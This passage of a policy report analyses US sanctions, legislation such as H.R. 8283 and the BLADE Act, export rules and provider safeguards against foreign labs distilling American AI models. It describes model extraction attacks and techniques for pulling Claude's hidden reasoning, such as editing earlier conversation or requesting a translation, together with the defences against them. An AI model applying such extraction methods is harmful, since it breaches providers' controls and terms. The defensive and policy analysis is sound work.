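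A lab could also try to avoid the restrictions through a subsidiary. Just Security cites the risk-intelligence company Kharon, which documented listed Chinese technology companies setting up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. To prevent this, BIS wrote its Affiliates Rule, which extended the list in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. The rule adds their stakes together. If one listed lab owned 30 per cent of a data company and another owned 20 per cent, the data company would need licences too, even if it was not named on the list. A company owned personally by a lab's founder would not need them unless BIS had also listed the founder.

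BIS suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China. Unless BIS has extended the suspension, the rule has applied again since 10 November 2026. While the rule is suspended, BIS has to list each subsidiary by name.

Zhipu's record suggests that a listing does not by itself stop distillation. The US security agencies accused the company, now called Z.AI, of distilling models including GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year after the listing. This is only one case, and BIS had listed Zhipu over military work, so the company had no reason to expect to get off the list by not distilling American models.

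### Sanctions that are already available

IEEPA blocking goes much further than a listing. The President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and issues an order that sets out who may be sanctioned. The Treasury then names companies and people who fit. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to those named, and stop dealing with them. Under the Treasury's own 50 per cent rule, the freeze automatically covers majority-owned subsidiaries.

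An existing order on cyberattacks covers the use of computer intrusions to misappropriate economic resources for commercial advantage, and it might extend to distillation. Just Security recommends a new order, partly because the existing one allows only full blocking sanctions. A new order could include intermediate measures, such as barring American cloud companies from providing a listed lab with computing for AI training.

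The 2022 Act is narrower and less flexible. Once the President identifies a company under it, at least five of twelve sanctions must follow, unless the President waives them in the national interest. The twelve include a property freeze, placement on the Entity List and a ban on American investment in the company's shares. Individuals face a freeze on all their US property. As IAPS notes, the Act also covers anyone who gave significant financial, material or technological support to the trade secret theft, which could include the resellers that supplied accounts. The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026, but it is still unsettled whether a model's outputs can be a trade secret.

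Two further lists cover companies with ties to the Chinese military or security sector. The Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies restricts American investment in them, and a Defense Department list, known as Section 1260H, is the basis for limits on government purchasing. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek to its list. Neither list would cut off much of what a lab needs to train a model. According to Just Security, their main value is that they would make it harder for the labs to present themselves abroad as ordinary businesses.

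### H.R. 8283: who and what it covers

House Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. The original text gave the Secretary of State the leading role. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted an amendment by Huizenga that transferred nearly all of that role's duties to the Secretary of Commerce, according to IAPS.

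The bill is aimed at the "model extraction attack", which it defines as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet one of these conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
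- It breaks terms that specifically forbid the use of outputs to build another model.

An attack has to meet only one of the conditions, so it need not involve deceit. The definition sets no minimum number of queries, and it excludes anything that the terms allow or the model's owner has authorised.

The bill would let officials infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances such as their volume and timing, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and a match with the development schedule of another model. Anthropic relied on much the same signs in its February accusations. This clause removes the hardest problem of proof, because officials would need to show only that someone collected replies in order to train a model, not that the training took place. It also makes mistakes easier. For example, a Chinese software company might use Claude heavily through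 a reseller, but only to write its own code. It would have evaded a geographic restriction, and officials might take its volume of queries as a sign that it was collecting training data.

A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and lets customers use the model only through an interface the owner controls. The owner must be a US person. Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b would not count as an attack because that model's weights are free to download.

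The bill's consequences fall mainly on "entities of concern". A foreign company qualifies if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another designated country, or if such a company directs it. Any other foreign person qualifies by attempting an extraction attack. In effect, the penalties depend on a lab's conduct, wherever it is based. A French lab that copied Claude would be covered, while a Chinese lab that had never distilled an American model would face no penalty.

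It also covers "fraudulent account network providers", foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to entities of concern barred by a model's owner because of their location. It exempts services that only hide users' locations so that people in China can speak freely online.

### H.R. 8283: from assessment to sanctions

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce and other agencies would have to determine which entities of concern had carried out attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts. They would also identify any government bodies that had helped, count as far as possible the attacks attempted in the previous two years, and assess the damage. American AI companies could choose to take part and would get a confidential channel for reporting attacks. Congress would receive a report by day 210 and annual updates for three years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring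 American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the spending at about $35 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

Just Security expects the assessment to establish how central distillation is to each lab's work, and considers this particularly important because officials could then match the penalty to the conduct. The bill does not expressly require this finding. Officials might include it in their analysis of methods and consequences, but they would need evidence from inside the labs.

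The bill would name attackers on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. Being listed carries no penalty in itself, and the account suppliers would be listed only if they had conducted or directed attacks themselves. The list covers attacks "in the past year", which could exclude the best-documented campaigns. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials finished the assessment on the last permitted day, 30 June, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be too old to include. It ended on 5 June 2026, less than a month before the cutoff.

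By day 210, the End-User Review Committee would have to vote on whether to add attackers and account suppliers to the Entity List. The bill as introduced requires a vote only on those involved in attacks after the assessment is complete, although IAPS summarises it as a vote on the entities that the assessment identifies. If officials used all the time allowed, the required vote would cover only one month of conduct. BIS could still list a lab for earlier campaigns under its existing powers, but a lab that stopped before the assessment was finished would avoid the compulsory vote, which gives it a reason to stop early.

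The same clause contains the 50 per cent ownership test. The committee would have to consider any affiliate connected to an identified company by direct or indirect ownership totalling 50 per cent or more. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, the clause would not restrict these affiliates automatically.

The President could also block the property of entities of concern that the assessments identify, including for attacks made before the bill became law. Because this power works through IEEPA, the President would presumably still have to declare an emergency or rely on an existing one. Exceptions cover food, medicine and humanitarian aid, US obligations to the United Nations and other international commitments, and American intelligence and law-enforcement work. Anyone who broke the sanctions would face IEEPA's usual civil and criminal penalties.

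As the text is drafted, a reseller in Singapore that supplied fraudulent accounts and has no Chinese parent or controller could face a listing vote. But it could avoid the property freeze, which applies only to entities of concern, because it might not have attacked a model itself. IAPS suggests using "entities of concern" in both places for consistency, but the reseller might then avoid the vote as well.

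IAPS supports the bill and proposes additions. It wants officials to examine whether antitrust and privacy laws prevent AI companies from warning one another about attackers, and it wants departments to be able to share what companies tell them. It would also bar federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, with exemptions for national security and research. As drafted, that ban would cover any company based in China, regardless of its conduct, while the bill would otherwise penalize companies only for what they do.

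### The BLADE Act

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Senate's counterpart, the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act, on 5 August 2026. According to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), the bill would direct the executive branch to identify and publicly expose foreign attackers and to work with companies on detection. It would then authorise Commerce to impose export controls and the Treasury to impose financial sanctions.

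Both bills follow the same sequence of identifying offenders, publishing their names and permitting penalties. BLADE's sponsors say extraction attacks typically combine evasion of technical controls, fraudulent credentials and a breach of terms. A definition that required all three would be much narrower than the one in H.R. 8283, but the word "typically" suggests the sponsors are describing the problem rather than setting a legal test.

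BLADE has well-placed sponsors. Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and Andy Kim is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee for national security and international trade.

### The bills and the annual defence bill

Neither bill had become law by 8 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none in April. *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes the bill as part of a package of export-control legislation. According to Just Security, Congress might attach the package to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed a first version of the fiscal-2027 defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, 2026), but the Senate's version was stalled at the time.

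A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December and probably contains neither distillation bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures: congressional power over exports, chip tracking, and limits on chipmaking equipment. These match the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, which lawmakers had been trying to add since July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Faisal reports that on 3 December Scott approved the same three for inclusion. Scott's own bill, BLADE, was not among them. Still, the text runs to more than 4,000 pages and has a division for "Other Matters", so reporters could have overlooked a clause on distillation.

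The AI Overwatch Act would affect Chinese labs whether or not they had distilled anything. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the defence bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

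The Act would make listing a named lab matter less, since the lab could not get the most advanced chips anyway and Congress could stop H200 sales. During the ban, BIS also could not approve Blackwell chips for a lab as a reward for giving up distillation.

### The case for escalating in steps

Just Security shares IAPS's view that the labs will continue until distillation costs them more than it gains. Besides Entity List placement, IAPS recommends that officials assess sanctions under the 2022 Act, and it wants the White House to state publicly which powers it intends to use. Just Security proposes a definite order:

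1. BIS lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for all items, with a narrow exception for talks on AI safety.
2. The President issues a new order under IEEPA. It stops American cloud companies from supplying the listed labs with computing for AI training, and it allows the Treasury to freeze the property of executives, researchers and account resellers who took part in the campaigns.
3. If the labs carry on, the Treasury blocks the labs themselves. Foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that serve them risk the same treatment.

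One argument against immediate blocking is that it would invite Chinese retaliation and leave the government with little more to threaten. Under a gradual approach, officials would say at each step what a lab must do to ease the pressure, such as making verifiable commitments to end its campaigns and dismantle its account networks.

Just Security defends the optional sanctions in H.R. 8283 on similar grounds. Because they are optional, the President can postpone them or trade them for a change in conduct. That flexibility is also a reason not to begin with the 2022 Act, which requires sanctions once the President makes a finding. Just Security rejects that Act as a first step, partly because of the doubt about trade secrets. IAPS wants to resolve the doubt by amending H.R. 8283 to treat identified attackers as connected to significant trade-secret theft. That would make the 2022 Act easier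 to use, but could make it harder for a President to publicly identify a lab and then bargain with it.

The first step looks too weak to do much on its own. It would mainly cut a lab off from chips that Nvidia is no longer selling to China and from ordinary equipment that the lab may be able to get elsewhere. It is useful largely as a warning of the later steps, and BIS has so far held off listing even DeepSeek.

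It would also be hard to check whether a lab had kept its side of a bargain. Anthropic could see that the accounts it knew about were no longer active, but the lab might have switched to other resellers or bought saved replies from them. A lab that had stopped might be unable to prove it, and any department on the committee that suspected otherwise could refuse to remove the lab from the list.

The later steps would also burden American companies. Just Security expects cloud companies to face heavier screening duties. Blocking a lab could disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise awkward questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security proposes wind-down periods and general licences for harmless dealings. These would reduce the disruption but also give the labs more time to reorganise.

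### Whether the House bill would catch legitimate research

H.R. 8283 separates authorised distillation from theft, but the company that owns the model decides what is authorised. Supporters say that the bill does not restrict legitimate research, and FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, argues that it makes this distinction.

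In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado objects to basing sanctions on breaches of terms of service. The center is a think tank that wants Congress to pass an amended bill. Maldonado points out that these terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and may forbid things that pose little or no security risk. A company that tightened its terms could in effect widen the conduct that exposes a foreigner to federal sanctions.

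In the *s1* experiment, researchers trained a model on 1,000 of Gemini's worked answers. If a Canadian university team with an honest account repeated it without Google's permission, the team would meet the third condition in the bill's definition, and its members would become entities of concern. Officials would be very unlikely to sanction them, but only the officials' own judgment would prevent it. An American team would not be covered, because entities of concern must be foreign. The objection is therefore strong for researchers abroad and much weaker for those in the United States, who would mostly be affected through their foreign colleagues.

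Maldonado would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. This would exclude the Canadian team, and the government would lose little in the main cases, since Anthropic alleged tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The change would matter for the Alibaba researchers who wrote openly that they had trained models on OpenAI's output. If they used ordinary accounts, their work could count as an attack under the present text but not under Maldonado's version. Congress would have to decide whether it objects to a Chinese competitor learning from an American model or only to the deceit usually involved.

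Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. Protecting research and security testing would help people who probe closed models without permission. Open-source development needs the protection less, because the bill covers only attacks on closed models, but Maldonado worries that political pressure could later widen it. Maldonado wants the government to explain how its own practices fit the bill, since the Defense Department wants models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work. Maldonado accepts that training on lawfully licensed models is different from fraud and wants Congress to say so.

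Like IAPS, Maldonado wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to help companies defend themselves. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that a bill with a similar aim appeared in October. Better defences would be useful whichever sanctions the government chose, and they carry no risk of punishing the wrong lab.

The public list does carry that risk, because officials would probably depend heavily on what American AI companies told them, and the bill forbids officials to publish a company's confidential information without its permission. A competitor's records could therefore put a lab on the list, and the competitor would decide whether anyone else could see them. Maldonado would require a public summary of the evidence for each name, leaving out classified sources. Even a summary with no more detail than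 Anthropic's February post would let a wrongly accused lab at least begin to answer.

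## Closing off access to the models

No existing measure short of a full property freeze clearly forbids an American company from selling a Chinese lab access to its models. The companies choose their own customers and set the conditions by contract, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made different choices.

### What the law leaves to the companies

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced models to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of firms with alleged military ties. The sales were still lawful. US export controls apply to particular organisations and places, and Singapore is not restricted, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

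In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS took the similar view that a company does not export a program by hosting it on an American server and letting foreigners use it, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary Claude subscription seems to fit that description, because the customer sends and receives text while the model's weights stay on the server.

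The November 2026 rule narrows BIS's old position for rented computing power, but it applies only above 12,000,000 TPP, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Distillation needs much less. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would have produced 28.8 billion tokens in 45 days, if the average reply had 1,000 tokens:

28.8 billion tokens ÷ 3.9 million seconds ≈ 7,400 tokens per second

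Generating text at that speed would probably take far fewer than 750 chips. It is also unclear whether BIS would treat a model's replies as computing power.

The government has sometimes intervened over individual models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic disabled them worldwide. But there is still no general rule against selling model access to a Chinese lab, and the measures reporters found in December's defence bill concern chips and chipmaking equipment.

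### Three companies, three policies

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in China | None | No direct access | Available in Hong Kong |
| Chinese-owned companies abroad | Banned | Allowed where OpenAI can monitor use | Allowed in Singapore |
| Training rival models on outputs | Banned without permission | Banned, with exceptions | Distillation banned without permission |

Anthropic also excludes Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to RTÉ. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could get around the ban through a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route to any company controlled by an excluded country, including those more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with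 intelligence services wherever they operate. An executive put the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A further update, in effect since 12 November 2026, clarifies which people and businesses the regional restrictions cover.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it does not base its decisions on a company's nationality alone. It serves Chinese-owned customers in places where it can check compliance and look for distillation, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). In June it cut off users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and informed the US authorities. Google relies on its ban on distillation and concedes that geographic restrictions are easy to get around.

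Anthropic therefore applies its own headquarters test, while OpenAI and Google are closer to a conduct test. Anthropic's policy shuts out a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore that has never trained a model. OpenAI can keep the studio as a customer, and it can see what an openly registered Alibaba subsidiary is asking. But the subsidiary can also use its legitimate account to collect replies until someone notices. If Anthropic's allegations are right, its ban did not keep Alibaba away from Claude, though the operators had to disguise themselves. Anthropic admits that enforcement is difficult.

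### Checking who the customer is

Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask some users to prove their age or identity. Users may have to upload a passport or driving licence and sit for a facial scan, according to the Miami Herald, which links the change to the spread of age-verification laws. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* says Anthropic may store the documents and measurements of the user's face. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects some users to leave and others to dispute the fairness of appeals.

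Despite that intrusion, the policy probably does little against a large distillation campaign. It exempts business customers, including those who use the API, which lets software send prompts automatically. An identity document also shows who opened an account, but not who employs that person or where the replies will go. Anthropic's tighter checks on education, security-research and startup accounts seem better aimed, since SecurityBrief UK reports that fraudsters often use these categories. But the checks are a nuisance for genuine applicants, and a new startup may have little paperwork to show.

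Checking ownership is harder. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Hong Kong, which owns 80 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives 48 per cent, which is under Anthropic's threshold, yet the Beijing company controls both firms. Anthropic's wording about control would presumably cover the software firm, but Anthropic would need reliable company records from two jurisdictions to establish who controls it. If Anthropic relies on customers to declare their owners, it will exclude only the firms that answer honestly.

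Many customers reach a model through another company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also binds people who use Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, although Anthropic depends partly on those companies to identify them. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has gone further by requiring its approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Using a model only for an app's own features does not in itself require approval. Some products will be hard to classify, such as a writing app with a chat box that accepts any question. Approval also delays honest intermediaries and gives OpenAI a say over businesses that help customers compare its models with its rivals'.

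### Watching what customers do

Monitoring can reveal patterns that no identity document would show, but it requires the provider to examine customers' prompts. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the replies. The provider will then struggle to spot a pattern that develops over several weeks.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the records needed to detect misuse stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on the Fable 5 and 5.1 models. Anthropic was mainly concerned about cyberattacks and stolen customer credentials, but the same records could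 help it recognise distillation. The compromise is likely to suit a bank better than a small company, which would have another system to run.

### Anthropic's October safeguards

Anthropic described its most developed defences in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026). They focus on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which distillers value more than the answer.

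Anthropic trained student models on either full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 or summaries of it, then tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The student trained on full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent, and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent, or 43 fewer problems, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes the data less valuable, but the student trained on summaries still programs well. How much of that ability came from the summaries depends on how well the student did before training.

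Customers who use the API receive Claude's reasoning as an encrypted block. They send the block back with each new message, along with the earlier conversation, so that Claude can continue its work. Because Claude can read the block, a customer could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the conversation that came before the block.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any have changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let Claude answer without the block. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a distiller cannot easily move saved conversations to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

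Legitimate developers also edit conversations. Some shorten old messages to save space, and others add reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. These developers may have to rewrite their software. If they drop the reasoning instead, Claude may have to redo it, which can considerably increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools, and people who use its ready-made products don't need to do anything.

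To limit disruption to established customers, Anthropic began with API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it sees the most distillation. Older accounts remain exempt on models such as Opus 5.5, but not on Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. This exemption makes older accounts more valuable to distillers.

Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that look for and block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. For example, they have caught people asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 per cent. If that low rate applies to each request, a company whose software sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day could still have up to 100 blocked.

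Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. Distillers now pay for repeated probing, though honest customers also pay when a safeguard occasionally blocks their requests by mistake.

Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. A wrongly closed account can halt a small company's work, so closing accounts this quickly requires a fast appeals process. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

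### How far the safeguards go

Anthropic estimates that the new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, but calls the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the estimate would miss distillers using an undetected method. The result is still important because Anthropic achieved it without any new law. It has some support from news reports that the blocks have delayed at least one Chinese model.

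The remaining 1 to 10 per cent may still be enough to improve a model. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's lost 99 per cent of its 28.8 million exchanges, it would keep 288,000. *s1* improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 well-chosen examples, but teaching a model many kinds of programming takes far more. A distiller with fewer replies would have to choose its questions more carefully.

A foreign lab could also buy conversations that other people have had with Claude. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. The seller's customers may be genuine programmers whose prompts contain nothing for a classifier to flag. Encryption would keep Claude's full reasoning out of those conversations, but the buyer would still get the answers, including working code.

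A distiller might switch to a less protected American model, so Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences. It also points out that they have a financial incentive not to, because defences are expensive and distillers pay for what they use. A company that acts alone loses that revenue and a competitor may gain it, which is the best argument for a government requirement.

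### Requiring companies to identify customers

The nearest American precedent is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreigners who used their services to train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rule would also have let Commerce restrict or ban accounts in particular countries or for particular customers.

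The Biden administration never finalized the rule. The customer checks were based on an order Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. The reporting duty was based partly on Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have done little to prevent distillation. It covered services on which customers can run software they choose, such as rented servers, and a customer who only sends prompts to Claude is not running their own software. A new rule would have to name model providers explicitly and specify which customers they must check.

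Limiting the checks to heavy users would spare most people but miss distillers who spread their queries over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts, as in the alleged Alibaba campaign. A threshold low enough to include them would require millions of people to show identification. Regulators could instead require checks when accounts share payment methods or behave alike, though the provider would have to detect the network first. Collecting identity documents would be most useful after monitoring has found something suspicious.

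### Controlling model access as an export

BIS could require a licence for access to certain models, as it now does for some rented computing power. The sales in Singapore prompted calls for this. BIS would have to depart from its opinions on hosted software, and it might need clearer authority from Congress.

The control could apply to companies based in Country Group D:5, to labs that had distilled a model, or to both. Either way, the provider would have to know who its customers were, so a licence requirement could not replace identity and ownership checks. It would mainly raise the penalty for skipping them. It would also stop a company from openly serving a large Chinese customer, as OpenAI and Google have done. The events of June show the risk that a provider unable to quickly separate permitted from forbidden users will switch a model off for everyone.

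Putting a lab on the Entity List has a less certain effect. A listing restricts items subject to the EAR. Under BIS's earlier opinions, a reply from a hosted model is probably not such an item, but a coding program that runs on the customer's own computer might be. American companies would therefore have to work out which parts of a service they could still provide.

Many providers would probably refuse the customer rather than take on the extra screening that Just Security expects. Blocking the lab under IEEPA would be clearer, because it would forbid the sale of the service itself.

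### Why open-weight models are out of reach

All of these measures work only if a provider can refuse requests. When an American company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer then has no account to close and no record of the prompts, and it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Export law does little to restrict access to published models. The EAR generally do not apply to software and technology that the owner has published for anyone to use. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models had BIS not withdrawn it, did not cover published weights.

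An open-weight model is also easier to distil. A provider such as Anthropic returns only the text that Claude generates. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also see the probability it assigned to each alternative word, which gives them more information from each example. They can also skip distillation and continue training the model directly.

The loss is limited because leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. IAPS cites a British government assessment that the best Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by about eight months. A Chinese lab gains little from an American open-weight model weaker than one it already has. If American companies published their best models, a ban on access to Claude would matter much less.

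Chinese open-weight models create a different problem, because closing accounts would not undo the spread of abilities already taken from American models. Just Security describes an analysis of how those abilities spread from a few labs to others through published methods and freely available weights. A lab that had never queried Claude could benefit this way.

### Sharing warnings between rivals

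A network of fraudulent accounts may use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each company could detect the network sooner if the others shared the signs they had seen, such as internet addresses, patterns of account creation and new ways of extracting reasoning. The companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

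Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Companies are unlikely to face legal trouble for warning each other that a certain address is sending suspicious prompts. Agreeing that none of them will serve a certain customer is legally riskier, especially if the customer is a startup building a rival model. Under such an agreement, one company's mistake could cut the customer off from every leading provider.

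Just Security argues that narrow exchanges of security information would probably survive under the rule of reason, the test by which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But the outcome depends on the facts of each case, and cautious company lawyers may prefer to share nothing. Evan Miller, a lawyer, is less concerned about safety cooperation in general, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes with different degrees of protection.

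Cybersecurity offers a useful precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) declared that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress put that protection into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation, and Just Security recommends following it with a statutory safe harbour. The agencies are also updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

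Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw it. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to protect legitimate work on AI security risks. The October bill on distillation guidance, which Johnson reported, would also bring companies together on cyber defence. IAPS wants any change to be narrow enough to preserve competition and data privacy.

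A broader dispute has made this modest request harder to grant. AI companies have also sought an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow down development. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption through Congress. The administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", meaning an effort to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity.

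Those objections apply much less to sharing signs of fraud. A safe harbour could cover technical indicators while leaving each company to decide whether to close an account. A warning from Anthropic would then prompt OpenAI to investigate a customer without requiring it to drop that customer.

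## Closing off rented computing in overseas data centres

A Chinese lab that loses its access to Claude still needs computing power to train its own models, and until November 2026 it could rent as much abroad as it could afford. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip over a network receives none of these.

BIS accepted this reasoning in its 2009 and 2014 opinions, long before it mattered for AI. US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in places to which shipping the same machines would have required a licence, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The gap grew as BIS tightened its controls on the chips themselves.

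### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control where in the world large clusters of chips could be built. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers. Officials would have considered the destination, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security. A company from a favoured country could have built data centres around the world under a single authorisation. The rule would also have required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that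 month that it would not enforce the rule.

The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, removing the worldwide licence requirement for chips, several of the exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which matters here because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that foreign data centres rent out.

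BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so repealing it changed little in practice. But the repeal left US export law with no licence requirement written specifically for sending a finished closed model abroad, even though a data centre in Japan may need a licence to let a Chinese lab train a model on its chips.

### How section 744.24 works

The remote-access rule adds a new section, 744.24, to the EAR. Under it, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the seller knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has an order for 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from an operator in Japan, and a Beijing lab has agreed to rent half of them. The server maker would need a licence, even though Japan is a US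 ally and the buyer is Japanese.

According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers advanced AI chips, the computers built around them, and related software and technology. It also covers servers listed elsewhere on the US control list if they contain such chips. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. It also excludes chips too weak for the control list's AI categories, no matter how many a lab rents.

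Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company disregards obvious facts or avoids finding them out. The server maker in Taiwan could not protect itself by declining to ask about the operator's customers, especially if the operator had announced its deal with the lab. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries.

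The headquarters test applies to a company based in one of those countries and to any company whose ultimate parent is based there. It handles layered ownership better than a percentage test, because a Singapore firm that a Beijing company controls through a partly owned holding company still has its ultimate parent in Beijing. A lab that rented through an independent reseller would still be covered, because the section includes computing that a data centre supplies indirectly. A lab that moved both its headquarters and its parent company to Singapore would probably escape the test, though officials might dispute whether the move was genuine.

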